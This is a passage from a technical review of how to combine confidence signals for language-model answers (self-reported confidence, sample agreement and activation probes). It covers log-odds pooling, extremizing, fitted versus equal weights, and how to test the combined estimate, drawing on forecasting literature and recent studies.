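With γ = 1, this formula gives the plain average of the log-odds. With γ = n, it multiplies the odds and counts the base rate once. Choosing γ above 1 is called extremizing, because it moves the estimate further from the base rate than the plain average is.

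| γ | Combined estimate from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.93 |

Many forecasters extremize an average forecast by moving it towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that this can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If it rains on 20% of days in a region and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have evidence for rain. The estimate should therefore move up, away from 20%, even though 0 is closer than 1.

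Changing γ doesn't change the order of the answers if they all share one base rate. The estimates of 0.76 and 0.93 give the same ranking and the same AUROC, so someone who only wants to check the least certain answers first can ignore γ. γ matters when the probability itself is used, for example to accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities can change the ranking, because log-odds give more influence to scores near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.98 and 0.5 have an average probability of 0.74, which ranks below a pair of 0.8s. Averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.875, which ranks above that pair. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds and would override every other channel. Sample agreement reaches 1 whenever all the samples match, and isotonic regression can also return 1, so a log-odds pool needs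 a cap on its inputs. Murphy's system limits submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98.

Some evidence suggests that extremized log-odds work well in practice. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, Satopää and others had earlier multiplied the average log-odds by a fitted factor. On real forecasts, this method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and two more elaborate pools.

### Why the average of calibrated scores is underconfident

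In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average is too close to the base rate.

A short proof for two scores compares the variance of the average with its covariance with the mark y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Let q = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1. If a score is calibrated, the average mark at each value of the score equals that value, so the covariance of the score with y equals the variance of the score. Therefore

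Cov(y, q) = w Var(p₁) + (1 − w) Var(p₂).

Both scores have the base rate as their mean, which gives

Var(q) = w Var(p₁) + (1 − w) Var(p₂) − w(1 − w) × mean of (p₁ − p₂)².

If the scores ever differ, the last term makes Var(q) smaller than Cov(y, q). The two would be equal if q were calibrated. The least-squares line for predicting y from q therefore has a slope, Cov(y, q)/Var(q), above 1, so the share of correct answers rises faster than q does.

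The size of the effect is clear in the earlier example, where two independent channels give scores of 0.8 or 0.2 and half of the answers are correct. Each score has a variance of 0.09, so Cov(y, q) is 0.09 with equal weights. The scores differ by 0.6 on 32% of answers, which reduces Var(q) by ¼ × 0.32 × 0.36, or 0.029, from 0.09 to 0.061. The slope, Cov(y, q) / Var(q), is therefore about 1.5.

| Scores | Share of answers | Average | Share correct | Beta-transformed average |
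|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last column shows the repair that Ranjan and Gneiting propose. They pass the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, an adjustable curve from 0 to 1:

p = B_{α,β}(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ).

With α = β = 1, the curve is a straight line and leaves the average unchanged. When α and β are equal and greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped and pushes values away from one half. The table uses α = β = 3, for which B(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵. This symmetrical curve would be wrong for a base rate of 0.6, because it would turn an average of 0.6 into 0.68 even if no channel provided any evidence. Unequal values of α and β can correct this. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) choose α, β and the weights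 together by maximising the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the repair in a simulation with three forecasters who shared one piece of information about a quantity and each had another piece of their own. They fitted the formulas to 500 cases and tested them on 500 more. The average logarithmic score (higher is better) was −1.992 for the best single forecaster, −1.922 for the linear pool and −1.886 for the beta-transformed pool. The linear pool was underconfident but still did better than any one forecaster, and the beta transformation increased its gain over the best forecaster by about half.

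The beta transformation gives the same result for any inputs with the same average. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.7, and so do two scores of 0.7. If the scores in each pair come from independent evidence and the base rate is one half, the combined estimate should be 0.90 for the first pair and 0.84 for the second.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Cambridge example, where the average was exactly right, because the scores there are calibrated only for their own readings of the question. If half the questions that get a score of 0.8 for Massachusetts mean England, and the claim is usually less likely to be true there, then 0.8 is too high across all of those questions. Recalibrating each channel on the same marked answers makes it calibrated across all those answers, so the theorem applies and the plain average will be underconfident.

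According to Satopää and Ungar, a weighted average can be as confident as the evidence allows only if one source contains all the useful information and gets all the weight. Gneiting and Ranjan explain that averages often work well anyway because real forecasts tend to be overconfident, and averaging offsets this. Raw self-reports that cluster at 95% might benefit in the same way, but recalibrated ones have no overconfidence left to offset.

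### How much to extremize

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, relate the right amount of extremizing to how much information the forecasters share. In their first example, someone draws a coin at random from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. Two forecasters who see this flip should each give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads, and the combined probability is also 2/3. If they see different flips of the same coin and both land heads, each still says 2/3, but the combined probability is 4/5.

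The two forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula can determine which answer is right from these numbers alone. You can find out from a record of outcomes over many such pairs, because the coin will be two-headed 67% of the time if the forecasters saw the same flip and 80% of the time if they saw separate flips.

In the partial-information framework, each forecaster makes the best use of part of the available information, and forecasts differ because forecasters have different parts. Satopää and colleagues contrast this with the measurement-error framework, in which everyone estimates the same underlying probability and forecasts differ only because of random mistakes. Averaging is suited to reducing random mistakes, but it doesn't pool the forecasters' separate information.

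To get numbers, they model the information as many small pieces of positive or negative evidence. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of a share δ of the pieces, and a fraction λ of that share is also visible to the other forecaster. Forecasts are combined on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(p), which is similar to log-odds. For two forecasters who give the same probability, the model implies that the average should be multiplied by

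2/(1 + λ) × √[(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ/(1 + λ))].

The first factor is Clemen and Winkler's equivalent number of independent sources, where λ is the correlation. The second factor accounts for the smaller uncertainty that remains once both parts are known. In the table, two forecasters each see 30% of the information and give a forecast of 0.7.

| Overlap (λ) | Multiplier | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
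| 0 | 2.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

With no overlap, multiplying the odds would give 0.84 instead of 0.92, because the two models define "separate evidence" differently. Satopää and colleagues treat the evidence as parts that together decide the outcome, like votes in two districts of one election. The odds formula treats it as separate signs of an outcome that is already settled, like two medical tests for one disease. Confidence channels are more like the tests, because the answer is already right or wrong when they score it. In both models, less overlap calls for more extremizing.

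Partial overlap also means that two forecasts leaning slightly towards yes can need to be combined into a fairly clear no. Tammet and colleagues show this with two sources and a base rate of one half. The sources share a clue that is right 80% of the time, and each also has a private clue that is right 75% of the time. Suppose the shared clue points to yes and both private clues point to no. Each source then has odds of 4 × 1/3 for yes, a probability of 0.57. Combining all three clues, with the shared one counted once, gives odds of 4 × 1/3 × 1/3, a probability of 0.31.

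No value of γ can turn two scores of 0.57 into 0.31 without making the other estimates much worse. The best weight on each source's log-odds was 0.6, equivalent to γ = 1.2. Even with that weight, the pool's gain over always answering 0.5 was about 9% smaller than the gain from the correct probabilities.

Any formula for combining the scores needs some assumption about how the sources overlap. Chen and colleagues show that if the sources can depend on each other in any way, no formula has a better worst case than always answering 0.5. For example, two sources might each have one random bit, with the event happening exactly when the bits match. Each source alone can only give an estimate of 0.5, although the two bits together determine whether the event happens.

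Chen and colleagues also find that when two sources have separate evidence but the base rate is unknown, a log-odds pool minimises the worst-case loss by giving each source a weight of 0.585. In the worst case, the mean squared distance from the ideal estimate is 0.026, compared with 0.063 for simple averaging. These weights could help with a new kind of question that has no marked answers yet. For scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the pool gives 0.86, while the ideal estimate would be 0.93 if the base rate were known to be 0.6.

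### The cost of the wrong formula

Tammet and colleagues compare the formulas by their logarithmic score in bits, scaled so that always answering one half scores zero. The table shows three of their simulations, each with two sources.

| Situation | Average | Average log-odds | Multiply odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative readings, one of them meant | 0.060 | 0.058 | −0.025 |
| Separate evidence, calibrated scores | 0.326 | 0.345 | 0.415 |
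| Separate evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.367 | 0.382 | 0.264 |

Multiplying the odds is best in one case, but in another it is worse than having no scores. Averaging the log-odds is best or close to best in two cases and loses 17% of the possible gain in the third, so it is a sensible default when nothing is known about the overlap. In a separate simulation with a base rate of 0.3, counting the base rate twice lost about 16% of the possible gain.

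Comparing accuracy alone can miss these differences. With two scores, all three formulas give a result above one half exactly when the scores sum to more than 1, but they lead to different decisions at other thresholds. In one test, the penalty for reviewing an answer was a fifth of the penalty for releasing a faulty one. When the scores drew on separate evidence, averaging led to an avoidable penalty of 0.182 per answer, compared with 0.165 for multiplying the odds.

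### Three ways the channels could be related

Suppose the network forms one internal estimate of whether its answer is correct, and each channel reads this estimate with some random error. Averaging then cancels part of the error. Murphy uses this model for K repeated forecasts by one system. The log-odds of the forecasts vary around a hidden value with variance σ², and the hidden values vary around the base rate with variance τ². The best estimate multiplies the distance between the average log-odds and the base rate by

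Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²).

This factor is below 1, so it pulls the estimate towards the base rate, which is the opposite of extremizing. If 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 were raw readings of this kind, σ² would be about 0.87. With τ² = 1, the factor would be 0.78 and the estimate 0.73.

Recalibrated scores need a different adjustment. Recalibration moves each score towards the base rate to allow for noise, but averaging removes some of that noise, so the average should move slightly away from the base rate. Under Murphy's model, the factor for this adjustment is approximately K/(1 + (K − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the raw readings. If r is 0.8, the factor is 1.15 and the combined estimate is 0.78.

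Murphy tested averaging on 400 forecasting questions, with five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on each. Averaging log-odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities, and moving the average towards one half did not improve results in cross-validation. The runs made different web searches, so they probably had some separate evidence, which would reduce the need for this adjustment.

If each channel instead has evidence that the others lack, the odds should be multiplied, which gives 0.93 in the example. If one channel contains everything useful in another, the poorer channel should be dropped. The estimate is then 0.9 if the channel with 0.9 contains all the information in the other two, or 0.7 if the channel with 0.7 does. Chen and colleagues confirm that following one source alone is optimal when it is known to be better informed in this sense. A simple check is to take marked answers with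 nearly the same score on the better channel and see whether the other channel still separates right from wrong among them.

Probably none of these descriptions fits a language model exactly. Full independence is the least plausible, since all three channels depend on the same network weights and the same prompt. If the model misinterprets the question, that error may affect the self-report, the samples and the activations. Using γ = 3 would then count one piece of evidence three times.

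The idea of a single internal estimate is also too simple, because sampling performs extra computation. Each new sample can follow a different line of reasoning and reach an answer that did not appear in the original run. Sample agreement can therefore add evidence to a probe score, even though both come from the same network. In principle, the agreement could be predicted without sampling, given unlimited computing power, because the network weights and the prompt fix the probability of every possible sample. But a logistic regression on one layer does far less computation than that would require.

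A real probe also makes its own errors. In the study by Tan and colleagues, probes detected self-consistent errors less well when they were trained on a different set of questions. The activations were the same, so the probes caused the drop in performance. Averaging several probes might remove some of this noise, but it would not add new information about the answer.

The same study is evidence against dropping the probe and relying on agreement, which cannot detect those errors. The self-report is a more likely candidate for removal when a good probe is available. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* traced the self-report to a stored state that a probe could also read, although we would need separate tests to tell whether the channels share a single latent belief.

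Partial overlap is therefore the most reasonable starting assumption. For three recalibrated channels, this means using a log-odds pool centred on the base rate, with γ between 1 and 3. If there are enough marked answers, γ can be fitted to them. Without marked answers to measure the overlap, γ = 1 is safer. The table gives the formula for each situation and its result for scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

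| How the channels are related | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each score applies to a different reading of the question | Average the probabilities, weighted by the chance of each reading | 0.73 with equal weights |
| Noisy readings of one internal estimate | Average the log-odds, then recalibrate | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Partly shared evidence | Average the log-odds and extremize away from the base rate | 0.82 with γ = 1.5, 0.87 with γ = 2 |
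| Separate evidence | Multiply the odds, counting the base rate once | 0.93 |
| One channel contains all the information in the others | Use that channel alone | Its own score |

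## Setting the weights

Equal weights are the natural place to start because they need no marked answers. Marked answers can be used to estimate weights that suit the signals better, but errors in those weights can make the combined estimate worse than equal weights would.

Equal weights give signals equal influence only if their scores have a similar spread. If self-reports run from 0.9 to 1 and agreement runs from 0 to 1, their average mostly follows agreement. Recalibrating on answers marked right or wrong gives each signal a spread that reflects how informative it is. Without marked answers, one can cap each signal's log-odds and divide them by their standard deviation. The signals then have equal influence on the ranking, but the result is no longer a probability.

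### The forecast combination puzzle

In economics, a simple average of forecasts often beats a combination with carefully estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Wang and colleagues give a more recent example from the M4 forecasting competition, where an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. This is puzzling because the Bates-Granger weights can never do worse than equal weights if the forecaster knows the true error variances and correlation. In practice, forecasters have to estimate these from past forecast errors. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights.

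The two costs are easy to compare for two forecasts with errors e₁ and e₂. With weight w on forecast 1, the combined error is e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂), so its variance is a parabola in w:

V(w) = V* + (w − w*)² × D,

where w* and V* are again the best weight and the smallest variance, and D is the variance of e₁ − e₂. Equal weights therefore add (½ − w*)² × D to the variance. An estimated weight is a regression slope. From n past forecasts its variance is about V*/(nD), so using it adds about V*/n. Estimation pays off only when n is larger than V* divided by the cost of equal weights.

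The table returns to the airline example, with a standard deviation of 3 for forecast 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

| Standard deviation of forecast 2 | Best weight on forecast 1 | Smallest variance | Added by equal weights | Past forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 8.31 | 0.94 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 0.65 | 7.69 | 0.25 | 31 |
| 3.2 | 0.56 | 7.17 | 0.04 | 180 |

When the forecasts are almost equally good, it takes 180 past forecasts to justify estimating the weight, and even perfect weights would lower the variance by less than 1%. With k forecasts there are k − 1 weights to estimate, and estimating them adds about (k − 1)V*/n to the variance.

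Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, add that estimated weights can bias the combination even if every forecast is unbiased. The weights vary from sample to sample, and if they vary together with the forecasts, the errors no longer average out to zero. Estimating the weights also increases the combination's variance. A combination that is optimal in theory may therefore do worse than a simple average.

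It is also hard to tell from data which weights are better. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasts for which the best weight was 0.25, and tested whether equal weights did worse than estimated ones. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. They trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting the forecasts first and the weights afterwards, and find that fitting everything in one step, where feasible, avoids it.

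Smith and Wallis support the common compromise of estimating each forecast's accuracy but ignoring the correlations. For confidence channels, this would mean weighting each rescaled score by its own d, the distance between its means for correct and wrong answers. For channels with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 and a conditional correlation of 0.5, these weights give an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.785 for equal weights and 0.802 for the best weights.

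Published comparisons may overstate how well equal weights perform. Qian and colleagues point out that these comparisons often use forecasts already screened for quality, and that researchers have little reason to mention the simple average when it does badly. Adding one poor or redundant forecast can change the average a lot, and nobody screens the confidence signals for quality. A small model's self-report may be nearly useless, and averaging in both agreement and semantic entropy would count the same samples twice. Qian and colleagues suggest treating the simple average as one more candidate forecast, so that a combining method can fall back on it.

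### Fixed formulas for language models

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller proposed in 2023, was an early method for combining self-report with agreement. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) describe its two parts in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. The agreement score compares the answer with several sampled answers, using a weighted average of exact matches and the estimated probability that the texts do not contradict each other. For the self-report score, the model judges its own answer correct, uncertain or incorrect, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The final confidence is a weighted average of the two scores.

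CoCoA, a 2025 method by Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies its two parts instead. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, give the formula as

CoCoA = geometric mean of the token probabilities × average similarity to the samples.

A product penalises a low value in either part more than an average does. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as two scores of 0.7, but their product is 0.45 instead of 0.49. Multiplying is the same as adding logarithms with equal weights, so CoCoA also has fixed weights. The product needs recalibrating before it can be read as a probability of being correct. In the tests by Chauhan and colleagues, CoCoA was sometimes the best single score, for example with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The best fitted combination reached 0.84 there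 and beat CoCoA in all 24 settings that included both.

### Self-report with two samples

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested equal weights on 17 tasks with three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten answers to each question, each with a self-report of confidence, then repeatedly picked K of the ten at random and scored the most common answer among them. The combined score was the average of that answer's self-report, which was the mean confidence of the samples that gave it, and its agreement, which was the share of the K samples that gave it.

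| AUROC | Self-report, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering (8 tasks) | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other (6 tasks) | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, combining the two channels from two samples beat using either channel alone from eight samples. Most of the gain came from adding the second channel rather than the second sample. In mathematics, averaging two self-reports instead of using one raised the AUROC from 0.713 to 0.734, and adding agreement from the same two samples raised it to 0.842.

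AIME, a competition with only 60 problems here, makes up a third of the mathematics average. Without AIME, the combination scored 0.816 with two samples, practically equal to the 0.812 that self-report scored with eight. The combination with two samples beat both individual channels with eight on 14 of the 17 tasks, all except AIME, law and GPQA Diamond. When every method used eight samples, the combination won on all 17 tasks, which is the study's strongest evidence for using both channels.

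Changing K, the number of samples, also changes the answers being scored. A majority vote over eight samples removes many scattered errors that a random pick from two would keep, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones the model repeats. This probably makes the scores from eight samples look a little worse than they would if both values of K were compared on the same answers.

Del and colleagues found that the exact weight hardly mattered, as long as agreement and self-reported confidence both had some. With two samples, this is because agreement can only be 1 or 0.5. At equal weights, a disagreement lowers the combined score as much as a 50-point drop in self-report would. With only a quarter of the weight on agreement, a disagreement is still equivalent to a drop of about 17 points. Since reported confidence often varies less than that, most weights would produce nearly the same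 ranking, with the answers on which the samples agree first and self-report determining the order within each group.

Del and colleagues attribute the larger gain in mathematics to a lower rank correlation between the two channels there. They also report that the correlation rises with K, and conclude that the channels come to measure the same kind of uncertainty. Noise could explain that rise just as well, because agreement between two samples is a rough measurement. The correlation is also computed over correct and wrong answers together.

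Using the formula for normally distributed scores to estimate the conditional correlation from the combined AUROC gives a better comparison. With eight samples, the estimated correlation is about 0.03 for mathematics, 0.30 for science and engineering, and 0.24 for the humanities. These are rough figures, based on averages over models and tasks, but they support the claim that the channels overlap less in mathematics.

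### A strong channel with a weak one

Meyer and colleagues also averaged self-report and agreement with equal weights, using three extra samples, and found no reliable gain. The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek but fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet, whose Brier score also worsened from 0.049 to 0.069. These changes are very uncertain because each model made only eight or nine errors. The 95% interval for the change in AUROC runs from −0.029 to 0.086 for DeepSeek and from −0.089 to 0.063 for Sonnet, so a gain of several hundredths is consistent with the data for either model.

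Even so, there is good reason to expect less from equal weights here than in the study by Del and colleagues. Two rescaled scores with equal weights have a combined distance of (d₁ + d₂)/√(2 + 2r). This beats the stronger channel alone only if

r < (1 + d₂/d₁)²/2 − 1.

| Study | Self-report AUROC | Agreement AUROC | Equal weights help if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del and colleagues, mathematics, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.84 |
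| Meyer and colleagues, Sonnet | 0.937 | 0.790 | 0.17 |
| Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek | 0.956 | 0.765 | 0.01 |

Averaging the channels helps when they are about equally good, unless they overlap almost completely, but when one is much better, even slight overlap makes the average worse than that channel alone. The channels probably overlap somewhat in the Meyer study, because all the samples agreed on several wrong answers. Giving agreement less weight than self-report might still have helped. With DeepSeek's AUROCs and a conditional correlation of 0.2, the best weight on agreement would be about a quarter of the weight on self-report.

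Scale also matters for the Brier score. Sonnet's agreement was a poor probability estimate on its own, and Meyer and colleagues deliberately fitted nothing to labels, so they included agreement in the average without correcting it. Recalibrating it first might have prevented much of the damage.

### Fitting weights by logistic regression

With marked answers, the standard way to fit weights is a logistic regression on the channels' log-odds. For three channels,

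L(p) = a + w₁L(p₁) + w₂L(p₂) + w₃L(p₃),

where L is the log-odds. The fit chooses a and the weights to maximise the probability of the observed marks. This includes the earlier pooling formulas as special cases. If the channels are calibrated and have separate evidence, every weight should be 1 and a should be −2L(b), which counts the base rate b once. If the channels overlap, the weights should be smaller, and a channel that adds nothing should get zero. The regression can also work from raw scores, in which case one fit does both the recalibrating and the weighting, much like the one-step approach that Frazier and colleagues recommend.

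Small samples leave the weights very uncertain. For example, two rescaled channels with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 and a conditional correlation of 0.5 have correct logistic weights of 1.09 and 0.20. If 80% of answers are correct, 100 marked answers give each weight a standard error of about 0.3, so the weaker channel would get a negative weight about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 marked answers, the standard error falls to about 0.1.

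Regularization reduces this problem by adding a penalty to the fit. The usual penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so a very strong one makes the estimate equal to the base rate for every answer. For confidence channels, it makes more sense to pull the weights towards each other:

penalty = λ × Σ (wᵢ − w̄)²,

where w̄ is the average weight. With λ = 0 this is ordinary logistic regression. With a very large λ, all the weights are equal, and only their common size and the constant a remain to be fitted. That is Platt scaling applied to the average log-odds, and it also settles how much to extremize. Cross-validation on the marked answers can choose a value of λ between these extremes. Equal weights then play the part that Qian and colleagues suggest for the simple average, as a fallback the data can override.

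### Fitted weights on familiar questions

Chauhan and colleagues tested fitted combinations on four commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). The eight kinds of task covered mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long factual texts. For short answers, they combined 19 scores, including self-report, P(True), several token probabilities and several ways of comparing ten samples. They combined scores using logistic regression, a weighted average with tuned weights, and two methods based on decision trees. They fitted each method on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, over 25 random splits.

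The best of the four methods beat the best single score in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and task. This comparison uses the test results to pick both the best method and the best score, so the count doesn't show how well a method chosen in advance would do. Logistic regression alone beat the best single score in 25 of the 32 combinations, tied in five and lost in two, based on published figures given to two decimals. Its average gain in AUROC was about 0.017. The gain would probably be larger over a single score chosen in advance, because nobody could know beforehand which score would be best.

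Performance often levelled off after 100 to 200 marked answers for the tuned weighted average and after 200 to 300 for logistic regression. The total can be misleading, though, because fitting also requires enough examples of the rarer outcome, whether correct or incorrect answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 marked answers would include about seven errors. GPT-4o mini answered only 8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so 100 marked answers would include about eight correct ones.

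More inputs did not always help. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a combination without token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.857, while one with every score had 0.822. Fitting weights for 19 scores on so few errors may have caused some of the drop. Part of it must have another cause, because the best single score was also 0.01 lower in the comparison with every score, and adding scores should not lower the best one if the data are the same.

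Weights tuned only for ranking can produce a score that is poorly calibrated as a probability. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, the tuned average and logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.83, but their ECEs were 0.42 and 0.08, respectively. Chauhan and colleagues tuned the average for ranking only and required its weights to sum to 1, so it could not shift scores that were too high or too low overall.

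Chauhan and colleagues then trained on one data set and tested on another from the same domain, for example on two different sets of mathematics problems. The best transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Transfer reduced AUROC by at most 0.03. They did not test transfer between domains or models, and expect it could be much worse.

### Fitted weights on unfamiliar questions

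Althoubi tried a harder transfer, fitting a linear combination of six signals on MATH-500 and applying it to four other benchmarks, two of competition mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions. The signals were a probe, sample agreement, the entropy and log-probability of the answer tokens, output length, and a count of hedging words such as "maybe". He tested eight model settings, including the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off.

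Across all five benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was on average 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone. On the four benchmarks it had not been fitted to, the average difference was −0.0003. The combination did worse than agreement alone in five of the eight settings, and the individual differences ranged from −0.039 to 0.030.

The fitted weights for Qwen3 changed considerably when reasoning was switched on. Althoubi rescaled the signals, so the weights within a row are comparable.

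| Qwen3 model | Agreement | Probe | Answer log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning off | 1.94 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 8B, reasoning on | 1.02 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| 32B, reasoning off | 1.97 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 32B, reasoning on | 1.15 | 0.60 | −0.38 |

In the 8B model, the weight on answer log-probability went from positive to negative. Althoubi concludes that, with reasoning on, higher confidence in the answer tokens predicts a wrong answer. He suggests that the chain of reasoning has already committed the model to its answer, so the log-probability measures only how firm that commitment is.

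A negative weight is weaker evidence than that, because overlap with a stronger signal can also produce one. The 8B weights are also uncertain, because the model made two or more errors on only 25 of the 500 questions with reasoning turned on, and Althoubi reports no uncertainty intervals. The pattern across settings is more convincing, because the weight was negative in all four settings with reasoning and positive in three of the four without. Whatever the cause, weights fitted in one mode would be wrong in the other, even though the network is the same.

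Calibration sometimes failed when Althoubi moved a combination between model families. On Olmo-3, weights fitted to Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for weights fitted to Olmo-3 itself. The ranking was much less affected, with the AUROC falling only from 0.870 to 0.837. Weights fitted to Qwen3 did almost as well as Olmo-3's own, with an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.864. A combination may therefore transfer well or badly, and the only way to tell is to test it on marked answers from the new model. A small number of them might be enough to refit the constant and the overall scale of the weights.

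### Why the two studies differ

Chauhan and colleagues found that fitted combinations kept most of their advantage on new data sets, while Althoubi found no average gain on new benchmarks. One likely reason is that the new questions differed more from the old ones in Althoubi's study, which moved from open-ended mathematics to a mixture that included multiple choice. Chauhan and colleagues stayed within one domain and mostly within one answer format.

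A weight on output length that suits open-ended mathematics is too large for multiple choice, which helps explain why a change of format can do so much damage. Across Althoubi's models, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. Gemma-3 27B fits this explanation well, with the largest weight on length of any model, the largest drop in the AUROC of length on new benchmarks, and the largest loss from using the combination.

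Chauhan and colleagues also included a self-report and P(True), which was often among their strongest scores, while Althoubi's six signals included neither. Althoubi had few errors to learn from in the reasoning models, which got about 96% of their MATH-500 answers right. His baseline was also hard to beat, because agreement alone had an average AUROC between 0.845 and 0.898.

Neither study reports an equal-weight combination of the same signals, so the gains show that combining can help, but not that fitted weights are better than equal ones. Del and colleagues' results suggest that equal weights could achieve much of the gain when the channels are similarly strong.

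### What a probe adds to the other two channels

None of these studies measures how much a probe improves an estimate that already combines self-report and agreement. Del and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues combined self-report with agreement, without a probe. Althoubi combined a probe with agreement but not self-report, and does not report the result without the probe. Chauhan and colleagues could not read the activations of the commercial models they used, and they call it an open question whether combinations of internal signals could match sampling with less computation.

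The probe had the second-largest weight, after agreement, in all eight of Althoubi's settings. This is some indirect evidence that the probe added something on MATH-500, but it may not have helped on the other benchmarks, where the whole combination gained nothing on average.

A calculation can estimate how much a probe could add to self-report and agreement. Suppose those two signals together reach an AUROC of 0.82, as they did on science and engineering tasks with eight samples, and the probe reaches 0.80 on its own. If the probe's conditional correlation with each of the other signals is 0.4, the best combination of all three reaches about 0.85. If the correlation is 0.6, it reaches only 0.83. One could measure the gain directly by fitting the combination with and without the probe on the same marked answers, then comparing the two versions on new questions.

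### Choosing between equal and fitted weights

The choice depends on how many marked answers are available and how closely their questions resemble those the system will face. The number of cases of the rarer outcome, usually errors, is a better measure than the total. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten such cases per fitted weight. For three channels, that means 30 errors, or about 150 marked answers at 80% accuracy and 600 at 95%. The thresholds in the table are approximate.

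| Marked answers | Same model and similar questions | New model, domain or answer format |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal weights on rescaled scores | Equal weights on rescaled scores |
| Fewer than 30 errors | Equal weights, with only the constant and common size fitted | Equal weights, with the constant and common size refitted if there are any marks from the new setting |
| 30 to 100 errors | Logistic regression with a strong pull towards equal weights | Equal weights, unless fitted ones have already done better on a similar change |
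| More than 100 errors | Logistic regression with a weaker pull, chosen by cross-validation | Fitted weights only if the marks cover several domains and formats, and the weights work on ones left out of the fit |

Equal weights are a poor choice if one channel is known to be much stronger than the others, as self-report was in the Meyer study. If there are too few marks to fit weights, it is safer to use the strong channel alone or to give the others a small fixed weight, such as a quarter. A channel that barely varies, such as a self-report that is nearly always 95, should be left out. So should near-duplicates of another channel, since under equal weights each copy reduces the influence of channels that provide separate evidence.

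## Testing the combined estimate before relying on it

A combined estimate is only worth using if it beats the best single signal on questions that played no part in building it. Testing this requires separate sets of marked questions, one for choosing the best single signal and another, still unused, for comparing that signal with the combination. The comparison should be repeated on a different dataset and after any update to the model. The test should also cover the decisions that depend on the estimate, such as whether to show or withhold an answer, because ranking answers better doesn't guarantee better decisions.

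### The split and the baseline

All the answers to one question belong in the same set. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared ways of deciding when Qwen3-14B should answer a factual question. They used 2,000 questions for training, 500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. With the same split, a combined estimate can use the training set to train the probe and the calibration set to fit the recalibration and the weights and pick the best single signal. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, fitted a probe and the weights for combining it with entropy on the same answers. They acknowledge that this causes a mild bias, because the probe tends to get too much weight.

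Picking the baseline on the test set, as Chauhan and colleagues did, makes the baseline look too strong. If 19 scores all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.02, the highest measured AUROC will average about 0.84. That could hide a real gain of 0.03 from combining the scores.

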